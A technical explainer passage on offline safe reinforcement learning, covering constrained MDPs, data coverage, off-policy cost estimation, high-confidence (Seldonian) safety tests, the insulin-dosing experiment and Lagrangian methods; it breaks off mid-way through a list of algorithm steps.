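# Safe-by-construction agents: keeping to agreed constraints when learning from recorded data

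## The problem of learning within constraints from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to make a series of decisions that collect as much numerical reward as possible. In the standard form, the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour after it sees the results of its actions. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes. Offline safe reinforcement learning also requires the trained agent to keep within an agreed limit on harm or rule-breaking. This combination is attractive in fields such as medicine, driving and power grid operation, where experiments are dangerous and records already exist.

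### States, actions, cost and budget

At each step the agent observes a state *s*, such as a patient's current readings, and chooses an action *a*, such as the rate at which a pump delivers a drug. It chooses actions using a policy π, usually a trained neural network. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with a probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the learner does not know, and the agent receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which measures progress on the task. Constrained problems add a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), which measures harm or rule-breaking at that step, and a budget *b*, the largest total cost the operator allows.

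*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medical treatment as one example. In a simplified version, each step lasts one minute and a run is one patient's stay of *H* minutes. The cost is 1 for each minute the patient's blood pressure is below an agreed floor and 0 otherwise, so a budget of 20 allows 20 minutes of low pressure.

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective, up to the letter they use for cost, as

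$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce, given the randomness in the environment and the policy. The budget therefore limits the average over patients and does not guarantee that each patient stays within it.

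Many papers, including Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues' *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also multiply the reward and cost at step *t* by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This makes long runs easier to analyse, but a discounted budget of 20 then differs from a limit of 20 real minutes. With γ = 0.99, a minute of low pressure at step 400 counts for about 0.018 of a minute, and a patient whose pressure never recovers reaches a total of at most 100, however long the stay.

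### What the record covers

Each entry in the recorded data holds a state, the action taken, the resulting reward and cost, and the state that followed. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions. It may be a ward's doctors or an older controller, and is often a mixture that nobody can write down. Training uses the recorded entries without interacting with the environment, and Levine and colleagues stress that the new policy is deployed only after training has finished.

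Learning from recorded data cannot injure anyone during training, because the agent does not interact with its environment. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates representative algorithms by whether their theory guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both, and it credits every offline algorithm with safety during training for this reason. For three of the six offline algorithms in the table (COptiDICE, CPQ and CDT), that is the only safety guarantee. It is of little use to an operator, because the risk comes at release, when the policy takes all of its untried actions for the first time. The classical formulation of offline learning also makes no provision for correcting errors after release. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that formulation's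 goal as a fixed rule for direct deployment, with the correction of errors through further interaction left outside the learning objective.

An agent that avoided the risk by copying the record exactly would do no better than the behaviour policy, including on cost. An agent that improves on the record must act differently from it in some situations, so training it means answering what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, such as what would have happened if the doctor had chosen another dose. These are hard to answer because of distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the recorded data and those that the released agent meets. Different actions lead to different states, and a network's accuracy on recorded states is no evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

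Errors of this sort compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately easy case, in which every recorded state is labelled with the best action. A policy trained on these labels errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over a run of *H* steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is *C* + *H*²ε, where *C* is a constant. If the learner can instead run its policy and obtain labels for the states it actually reaches, the bound falls to *C* + *H*ε. For *H* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the terms that depend on *H* are 10 and 0.1. The square arises because a mistake at any step can carry the agent into states where ε no longer describes its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. These are worst-case bounds, and many real tasks are more forgiving (a patient's blood pressure tends to recover from one slightly wrong dose), but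 recorded data alone cannot in general establish that a task is one of them.

How bad the shift is depends on coverage: how well the recorded data contain the situations and actions that the new policy will meet and choose. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, use the common measure, the concentrability coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)},$$

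where μ^π(*s*, *a*) is the share of its (discounted) time that policy π spends taking action *a* in state *s*, and μ_D(*s*, *a*) is the share of that pair in the process that generated the data. Suppose that a certain dose in a certain condition makes up one entry in 10,000, while the new policy would be in that condition and choose that dose 1% of the time. The ratio is 100, and the estimate of what the dose does rests on a hundredth of the data that its importance would warrant.

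Theorems differ in which policies they require the data to cover. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes a coverage coefficient for one policy, normally the optimal one, from a uniform coefficient that takes the worst case over all policies. The one-policy condition is far easier to meet because the data need not cover every bad policy. If the data-collecting policy never visits some states that the optimal policy needs, the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that consistent improvement from the data alone is then impossible. It also notes that this coefficient cannot be computed exactly from data, since the optimal policy is unknown. Coverage therefore usually enters a guarantee as an assumption and seldom as a known number.

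*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains why constraints make all of this worse. A learner can tolerate considerable error in its reward estimates because it uses them mostly to rank actions, but it must compare its cost estimates with a fixed budget. If every cost estimate is 5 minutes too low, the ranking of policies does not change, but a policy with an estimated cost of 18 minutes and a true cost of 23 will appear to meet a budget of 20 and then exceed it in use. Optimisation also makes underestimates more likely than they would be by chance, because a search across many policies for high reward within the budget tends to select those whose cost the data understate.

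Ko and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises during training. Many algorithms alternate between improving the policy and estimating its cost, so they must estimate the cost of intermediate policies. The recorded data may cover the final policy well but these intermediate ones badly, and the inaccurate estimates then steer training in the wrong direction.

Another problem is that recorded data may contain no unsafe examples, as one would expect from a well-run hospital ward. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this case. Such data may cover good practice thoroughly without showing where danger begins, so the learner in that paper also receives a description of the constraint.

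### Three different limits

The CMDP's limit on expected total cost is the most common constraint in offline work, and there are at least two others that people have in mind when they ask for safety. One is a limit on the probability of a violation,

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big[\text{some } s_t \text{ in the run is unsafe}\big] \le p,$$

which the literature calls a joint chance constraint. The other allows no violation in any state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) expresses this with a function *h* that is positive exactly where a state breaks the rule, so that the agent must keep *h*(*s*) ≤ 0 throughout. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses a cost of 0 or 1 per step and requires a total of zero.

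Two hypothetical dosing policies each cause an average of 20 minutes of low pressure per stay. The steady policy causes exactly 20 minutes in every stay. The erratic policy causes none in 95% of stays and 400 minutes in the other 5%.

| Constraint | Steady policy (always 20) | Erratic policy (0 or 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 20 | Met | Met |
| At most 1% of stays exceed 20 minutes | Met (0%) | Broken (5%) |
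| At most 10% of stays contain any low pressure | Broken (100%) | Met (5%) |
| No low pressure at any time | Broken | Broken |

The limit on expected cost does not distinguish between the two policies. The probability limits do, but they accept different policies because one counts only long episodes as violations and the other counts every episode. A probability limit therefore depends on how the event is defined. If 400 minutes of low pressure does lasting damage and 20 minutes does none, the steady policy is clearly the one to release, but a method that uses only expected cost would not rank it higher.

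A limit on the mean cost also limits how often very bad runs can occur. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the mean is at most 20, a total of 400 or more can occur in at most 20/400 = 5% of runs. The erratic policy reaches this bound exactly. Wachi and colleagues' survey gives a related result for violations counted step by step: the probability of at least one unsafe state in a run is no greater than the expected number of unsafe states. A limit of 0.01 expected violations therefore guarantees at least a 99% probability of a violation-free run, but a limit of 20 guarantees nothing about that probability, since no probability exceeds 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost limit imply a probability limit, although the two are not equivalent.

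When the budget is exactly zero, all three limits are equivalent, because non-negative costs can average zero only if every run has zero cost (outside events of probability zero). Wachi and colleagues observe in their survey that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually lead to lower reward than constraints on an average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or an overvoltage in a power system, and soft limits where the system can recover from a violation or the constraint expresses a preference. By that standard, many of the applications that motivate offline learning need a hard limit or a tight limit on probability, but most offline learning algorithms provide a limit on the mean.

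### What "safe by construction" can mean

An agent is safe by construction if the way it was built guarantees that it will keep to its constraint, under stated assumptions. These are typically that the recorded data covers what the policy will do, that the cost labels are correct, and that the environment still behaves as it did during recording. If any of these assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer holds, though the agent may still behave well.

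The strongest way to enforce a constraint is to make unsafe actions unavailable to the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the shield, a component that removes actions judged too risky before the agent can choose them. This kind of enforcement applies at every step the agent takes and does not depend on how well training went, but it requires knowing which actions are unsafe. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a hard guarantee requires a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and the approach is inapplicable where no such model exists. In the offline setting, the model has to come at least partly from the recorded data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from a dataset but still assumes prior knowledge of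 which states are safe.

A weaker arrangement lets the agent choose any action but tests a policy before returning it. The procedure trains a candidate, estimates its cost from held-out data by off-policy evaluation (estimating how a new policy would do from data recorded under another), and returns nothing if the estimate leaves too little margin below the budget. The guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that this procedure returns keeps to the budget". Here δ refers to the draw of the data, not to the chance of harm to a patient. With δ = 0.05, at most one dataset in twenty would lead the procedure to release a policy whose true mean cost exceeds 20. Even a released policy that keeps to the budget may be the erratic one, with 400 minutes of low pressure in 5% of stays.

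A penalty on cost during training is the weakest approach. The learner maximises *r* − λ*c*, where the multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, and raises λ whenever the estimated total cost exceeds the limit. Nothing checks the finished policy or restrains it in use. Krasowski and colleagues class such methods as soft constraints, which usually lead to a safer policy but give no formal guarantee, and report that most research on safe reinforcement learning is of this type. A penalty alone does not make an agent safe by construction, though some penalty methods do come with a theorem. Ko and colleagues prove that theirs returns a policy within a margin ε of both the optimum and the constraint, provided the data cover an optimal policy and the chosen function classes can represent the relevant quantities. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four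 times the data.

Other authors classify methods mainly by the strength of their safety guarantee and less by how they achieve it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) has three levels, at which constraint satisfaction is encouraged, holds with a stated probability, or is certain. Krasowski and colleagues use a similar scale and reserve "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation, which excludes those that only verify a policy after training.

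Researchers use the word "safe" in several senses. They apply it to agents that cannot take certain actions, to policies that have passed a statistical test, and to policies merely trained with a penalty on cost. In "safe policy improvement", it means that, with high probability, a new policy earns at least as much reward as the baseline policy already in use, within some tolerance. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) offers distribution-free guarantees for safe offline reinforcement learning, but its ethics statement explains that the certificate bounds the composition of a training set, not the behaviour of the policy trained on it.

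## Estimating a policy's cost and testing it before release

A safety test before release depends on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the new policy's cost from runs recorded under the old one. An analyst can reweight the recorded runs or train a function to predict cost. Both estimates become less reliable as the new policy differs more from the old one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling weights each recorded run by how much more likely it would have been under the new policy π than under the behaviour policy π_b. For *n* recorded runs with total costs *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ, the estimate is

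$$\hat J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The probability of a run also depends on how the environment moves from state to state, but those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. The method therefore needs no model of the patient, but it does need the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each recorded action. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, assume that every run is labelled with the policy that produced it. Hospital records have no such label, so an analyst has to estimate the doctors' probabilities, and the errors multiply. Underestimating each probability by 10% over 20 steps inflates a weight by a factor of 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2.

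The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Otherwise, Thomas and colleagues prove, the estimate of a non-negative reward is too low on average, which is harmless when the goal is a lower bound on reward. The same error is dangerous for cost, because actions missing from the record add nothing to the estimate. One remedy is to scale each run's cost, *C*, to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate the average of 1 − *C* instead. Runs that could not appear in the record then count as if they had the maximum cost.

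Long tasks can make the estimate unreliable even when the record contains every action. Suppose a doctor chooses between two doses at each step and gives the higher one with probability 0.4, while the new policy gives it with probability 0.6. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.5 for the higher dose and about 0.67 for the lower. A run with the higher dose at all 20 steps has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. The average weight is 1, but a typical run has 8 higher doses and 12 lower ones, which gives it a weight of about 0.2. The estimate therefore depends on rare runs with large weights, and most datasets contain too few of them.

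The average squared weight roughly measures how much information is lost. Here it is about 22, so 500 recorded runs are about as informative as 23 runs of the new policy itself. Over 100 steps it is nearly 5 million. Weighting each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step reduces the problem for costs early in a run but not for those near its end.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids these products. It trains a critic *Q*(*s*, *a*), a function that predicts the total future cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the new policy afterwards. Training starts from *Q*₀ = 0 and repeats the regression

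$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{(s,a,c,s')} \Big( f(s,a) - c - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_k(s',a')\big] \Big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all recorded steps and 𝓕 is the class of functions that the critic may take, such as neural networks of a certain size. After one round the critic predicts the cost of a single step, after two rounds the cost of two steps, and after *H* rounds the cost of a whole run. Averaging its predictions over the recorded starting states, with the first actions that the new policy would choose, gives the estimate of *J_c*. The behaviour policy's probabilities do not appear anywhere, so the method can use records from doctors whose habits nobody has written down.

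Its weak point is the term *Q*ₖ(*s′*, *a′*), because the new policy would choose *a′*, and the record may contain that action rarely or never. The critic must then extrapolate, and the next regression uses the extrapolated value as if it were an observation. Suppose the record holds doses of up to 4 units, with a cost of 0.01 per unit. The new policy gives 6 units, at which blood pressure collapses and the cost is 0.5. A straight line fits the record perfectly but predicts a cost of 0.06 for this dose. Held-out records would not reveal the mistake, because they also lack doses above 4 units.

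The function class must also be able to represent the true cost function and, for the usual guarantees, the target of each intermediate regression. If it cannot, some error remains however much data the operator collects. Such errors are harder to notice than those of importance sampling, because a critic that extrapolates badly still produces a plausible number. With importance sampling, the analyst can detect a problem from a few enormous weights or an average weight far from 1.

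A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. For a task with a single step it is

$$\hat J_c = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a')\big] + w\,\big(c - \hat Q(s,a)\big),$$

averaged over the record. If the critic is accurate, the weight *w* multiplies only a small leftover error. If the critic is wrong but the weights are right, the second term cancels the critic's error on average. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea and report mean squared errors that are often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods. A more accurate estimate helps, but an operator still needs to know how far the true cost could lie above it.

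### An upper bound on cost

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest way to obtain such a limit. For *n* independent runs whose weighted costs lie between 0 and *w*_max, the true mean cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

$$U = \bar C + w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *C̄* is the average weighted cost in the sample. Take a cost between 0 and 1 for each run, such as the share of a hospital stay that a patient spends with low blood pressure. Let the budget be 0.10, the sample mean 0.03 and δ = 0.05. If the operator could observe the new policy directly, *w*_max would be 1. With 500 runs the bound would be about 0.085 and the policy would pass. With 100 runs it would be about 0.152, and the test would refuse the policy although the sample mean is the same. The policy needs 306 runs to pass.

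Recorded runs from another policy need weights, which increase *w*_max. In the following table, each run has 20 steps and the sample mean stays at 0.03. Only the largest ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities of an action changes.

| Largest ratio at each step | Largest weight | Upper bound with 500 runs | Runs needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (direct observation) | 1 | 0.085 | 306 |
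| 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.097 | 456 |
| 1.05 | 2.65 | 0.175 | about 2,150 |
| 1.10 | 6.73 | 0.398 | about 13,800 |
| 1.50 | 3,325 | 182 | about 3.4 billion |

With 500 recorded runs, the policy passes only if it makes no action more than about 1.2% likelier than before. A bound of 182 on the cost is useless because the cost cannot exceed 1.

Thomas and colleagues measured the same effect on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They used 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted reward was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, but the largest in the sample was only about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, while their new inequality gave 0.154.

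The new inequality caps weighted rewards at a threshold. The procedure chooses the threshold using a twentieth of the data (a threshold of about 100 worked best here) and computes the bound on the rest. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound on reward. Capping weighted costs would understate the worst runs and make the upper bound invalid. An operator can instead compute a lower bound *L* on the average of 1 − *C*, which gives an upper bound of 1 − *L* on the cost.

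Even the improved inequality needs a lot of data. In a simulator fitted to visits to a large company's website, the new policy got about 0.086 clicks per run of 20 steps and the old one about 0.0765. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million recorded runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many runs, which is far more than a hospital ward could.

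Approximate bounds need much less data. Student's *t*-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, and replaces the margin in Hoeffding's inequality with one that depends on the spread of the sample. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) compares the two bounds on a small prediction problem with a fairness constraint. To return a solution more than half the time, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 data points, and the version with the *t*-test needed about 1,500.

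The bootstrap, another approximation, draws many new samples from the existing one to see how much the mean varies. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) names robotics as a field where data are too scarce for the exact bounds, and notes that bootstrap bounds use data more efficiently.

The *t*-test can go wrong when harm is rare, which is the case that matters for safety. Suppose each run has a cost of 1 if the patient comes to harm and 0 otherwise, and 20 directly observed runs contain no harm. The sample has no spread, so the *t*-test puts the upper bound at 0 and the policy passes. A policy that harms 12% of patients, above the budget of 10%, has a 7.8% chance (0.88²⁰) of producing 20 harmless runs, so it passes more often than the promised 5%.

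When each run's cost is either 0 or 1, the binomial distribution gives an exact upper bound on the expected cost. With a budget of 0.10, a policy with 20 harmless runs still fails, because the bound is about 0.14. After 3 harmful runs in 100, the bound is about 0.076 and the policy passes, whereas it failed under Hoeffding's inequality, which gave 0.152. Some policies therefore fail only because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, and an operator can avoid this without making a doubtful assumption. The binomial bound does not apply directly to weighted costs, because these take many values.

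### The Seldonian test

A bound on one policy becomes a guarantee about a whole training procedure when the procedure returns only policies that pass. Thomas and colleagues call such procedures Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. If *A*(*D*) is the policy that procedure *A* returns when its data are *D*, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(J_c(A(D)) \le b\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

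The user supplies a measure of harm and a value of δ. The procedure's designer must ensure that the inequality holds without knowing the distribution of the data.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the usual procedure. It uses a lower bound on reward, whereas a constraint on cost needs an upper bound. The procedure chooses one candidate policy using a training set of one fifth of the runs, then computes the candidate's confidence bound on the rest, the test set. If the bound is on the wrong side of the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found".

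For each policy it considers, the search uses the training set to predict the bound that the test set would give, and it favours policies that are predicted to pass the test. Because such a search favours policies that look better on the training data than they are, the general algorithm in the 2017 preprint doubles the margin during the search. Another safeguard, from Thomas and colleagues, is to mix the candidate policy with the existing one. If the two are mixed equally, an action that the existing policy takes with probability 0.4 will have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the mixed policy. Mixing also keeps the importance weights smaller, which makes the bound tighter.

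The guarantee comes entirely from the final test, so none of these choices affects it. Even if the search uses a poor critic, a misspecified model or a badly tuned penalty, the probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit stays below δ. A bad search only leads to more refusals. This is the main attraction of the approach for neural networks, whose training is hard to analyse.

A refusal, reported as "No Solution Found", does not certify any policy, and the operator keeps the baseline. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page on the group's 2019 article in *Science*, the user may have asked for something impossible or supplied too little data for the required confidence. The output is the same in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from it whether more data would help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu,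 Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the test to language models, counts a refusal as safe by definition. In a hospital, that is reasonable only if the existing treatment is acceptable.

The measured error rates were well below the permitted 5% (δ = 0.05). Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a small grid world, mountain car and digital marketing, using the initial policy's estimated performance as the limit. They observed no wrongly accepted policies in the grid world or marketing, and a rate below 0.6% in mountain car. These rates are per test and do not measure the share of accepted policies that are unsafe. In mountain car, the exact bound produced improvements from 900 recorded runs, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50.

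### The diabetes experiment

The best-known application concerns insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. *Science* published the framework in 2019, and the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues describes an insulin experiment in detail. Before each meal, a calculator recommends a dose:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}.$$

A doctor sets *CF* and *CR* for each patient. If *CR* is too small, the patient injects too much insulin and blood sugar can fall dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). If *CR* is too large, blood sugar stays too high, which is usually less serious.

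The experiment used one simulated adult, who ate three meals a day at random times and of random sizes. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The researchers assumed that the doctor would propose a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for *CR* and 10 to 15 for *CF*, and drew each day's settings at random from those ranges. They then defined 27 candidates, each a smaller pair of ranges covering a quarter of the original area. The constraint was that hypoglycaemia, measured by how far and how often blood sugar fell below a set level, should not increase compared with the doctor's ranges. The procedure therefore also had to estimate hypoglycaemia under the doctor's ranges.

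With only 27 candidates, the researchers tested them all on the same days instead of splitting the data. They divided δ = 0.05 by 28, one share for each candidate and one for the baseline, so that all the bounds would hold simultaneously. The procedure returned the passing candidate with the highest estimated reward. The comparison algorithm chose from the same 27 candidates by estimated reward alone. The reward penalised low blood sugar, but the algorithm could still choose a candidate that increased it if that candidate reduced high blood sugar enough to compensate.

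Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned settings that increased hypoglycaemia, whereas the comparison algorithm often did. The Seldonian algorithm could improve on the doctor's ranges with three to six months of data, and sometimes with one month. With no errors in 200 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 1.5%.

Six months of data is far less than the 2 million runs in the marketing example, and the experiment's design explains much of the difference. The settings changed once a day, at random and with known probabilities, so each day had a single ratio instead of a product of ratios over many steps. That ratio was 4 for days whose settings fell within a candidate's ranges and 0 for all others. After rescaling, the estimate was essentially the candidate's average over the days within its ranges, about 45 out of 180, which is close to observing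 the candidate directly. The researchers reduced the noise further with a simulation of a different patient, although that patient's best settings would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in this one.

The result therefore supports using the test for small adjustments to an existing treatment that somebody has already varied at random. It is weak evidence for using the test on a neural network that learns from ordinary hospital records to choose a new dose every minute. The guarantee was also approximate because it used *t*-tests, and the experiment covered only one virtual patient. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not yet ready to test the algorithm on real people.

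### Reusing the test data

After a refusal, a developer may want to adjust the training and test again, but each new test is another chance for a policy that exceeds the budget to pass. Suppose 20 candidates all exceed the budget and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the true probability may differ, and the only general upper bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is uninformative. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with two policies, for which the error rate can reach 2δ.

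A stricter test for each candidate restores the guarantee. With δ/20 = 0.0025 per candidate, the bound for the earlier example with 500 directly observed runs rises from 0.085 to 0.107, and the policy no longer passes. It would need 612 runs to pass, twice as many as under the original test. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so testing a fixed list is practical.

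This correction requires that the list of candidates does not depend on the test data. A developer who learns only that a candidate failed, and who stops at the first success, still meets this condition, because the next candidate would have been the same whatever the test data contained. But changing the training after looking at the estimated costs, or at the runs in which patients came to harm, violates it, because the new candidate has in effect been trained on the test data. Its estimated cost is then likely to be too low.

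Using fresh data for every round removes this bias, but the chance of error still grows with each round. Thomas and colleagues originally gave a limit of 2δ on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds of improvement. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to the smaller of *k*δ and 1. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to a 60% chance that a hospital updating its policy every month will accept at least one bad policy within a year.

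The 2015 paper nevertheless recommends keeping old test data in its repeated procedure, arguing that the bias is small and that a growing test set gives much tighter bounds. That may be a sensible tradeoff in advertising, where the measured error rates were low, but the exact guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy.

### Changing conditions and hidden confounding

All of these bounds assume that the environment still behaves as it did during recording. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because this assumption may not hold. In a hospital, a new drug supplier or a different mix of patients could violate it, and a test on old records would not detect the change.

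Hidden confounding can invalidate the test even when nothing changes. It arises when whoever chose the recorded actions used information that affects the outcome but is missing from the record. Suppose half of the patients are frail, and doctors can see this but do not record it. A high dose harms 20% of frail patients and 2% of the others. Doctors give the high dose to 10% of frail patients and 90% of the others, so the rate of harm among recorded patients who received it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. A new policy that gives everyone the high dose would harm 11% of patients.

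Importance sampling does not correct this. According to the record, doctors gave the high dose half the time, so each such patient has a weight of 2 and the estimated cost is 0.038. With 5,000 records, Hoeffding's upper bound on the cost is about 0.073, which is within the budget of 0.10. The policy would therefore pass almost every time, although its true cost is over the budget and the test should pass such a policy at most 5% of the time (δ = 0.05). More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Fitted Q evaluation has the same error, because its critic learns from the same 3.8%.

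The diabetes experiment used random assignment, which prevents hidden confounding. Where doctors made the choices, an analyst can instead assume a limit on how much the missing information affected them, which is called sensitivity analysis. In this example, suppose an expert is confident that every patient had between a 10% and a 90% chance of receiving the high dose. The correct weight for a recorded high dose then lies between about 1.1 (1/0.9) and 10 (1/0.1), and may not be 2. Giving every harmed patient the largest weight raises the estimated cost from 0.038 to 0.19. This worst case exceeds the budget, so the test correctly rejects the policy. The recorded data cannot confirm the 10% and 90% limits, which come from the expert's judgement.

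## Optimising reward under a pessimistic estimate of cost

If a method underestimates cost during training, most of its policies will fail a safety test or, if there is no test, exceed the cost budget when deployed. Many offline algorithms therefore deliberately overestimate cost where the recorded data is sparse.

### The Lagrangian method and its failure on recorded data

The plain method is the penalty on cost described in the first section, with one critic for reward, *Q_r*, and another for cost, *Q_c*. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a high value of *Q_r* − λ*Q_c* and updates the multiplier by the rule

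$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c(\pi) - b)\big),$$

where η is a small step size and *Ĵ_c* is the estimated total cost. With a budget of 20 minutes of low blood pressure and η = 0.01, an estimated cost of 25 raises λ by 0.05 at each update and an estimate of 18 lowers it by 0.02. The method is called Lagrangian because λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a penalty.

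An agent that can interact with its environment observes its real costs, which correct the critic. With recorded data, λ depends only on the critic's estimate. In the earlier example of a policy with a true cost of 23 and an estimate of 18, λ falls towards zero, and the penalty disappears even though the policy is over budget.

Optimisation tends to produce such underestimates, as the first section explained. Suppose ten doses are missing from the record, each with a true cost of 23, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 18.4, so a policy that picks the dose with the lowest estimate will usually appear to meet the budget. A larger λ makes this worse because it gives the faulty cost estimates more weight in the choice of action.

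The usual defence is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, where the critic has data. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can conflict with the budget. Suppose half of the recorded runs take 10 minutes and half take 40, an average of 25. To meet an average budget of 20 minutes, a policy must reduce the share of 40-minute runs to a third. This changes the distribution over whole runs by about 0.057 in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the algorithm limits the divergence to less than that, no policy can satisfy both the limit and the budget.

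Xu and colleagues saw this conflict on simulated robots. Half of their data came from a policy that kept motor torque within a limit, and half from one that exceeded it. One method used two multipliers, one for the budget and one for closeness to the data. These rose in turn, and reward lost most of its influence on the policy. Discarding the unsafe half would remove the conflict, but it would also remove many of the high-reward steps that a better policy could use.

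Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the behaviour policy in 10,000 small, randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.09, algorithms that stayed close to the data kept to the limit better than a planner that treated the data as completely reliable. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.11, they all violated the limit badly, except for one that also used an upper bound on cost.

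### A game between policy and multiplier

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, treat the problem as a game over the quantity

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big).$$

One player chooses the policy to make *L* large, and the other chooses λ, between 0 and a cap Λ, to make it small. (The paper minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, which only reverses the signs.) Each round has four steps:

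1. Train a policy π_t on the recorded data with the combined reward *r* − λ_t*c*, ignoring the budget.
2. Estimate its reward and cost by fitted Q evaluation.
3. Average these estimates over all the policies so far, and average the multipliers too. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice.
4. Otherwise, update the multiplier using the excess cost *z_t* = *Ĵ_c*(π_t) − *b*:

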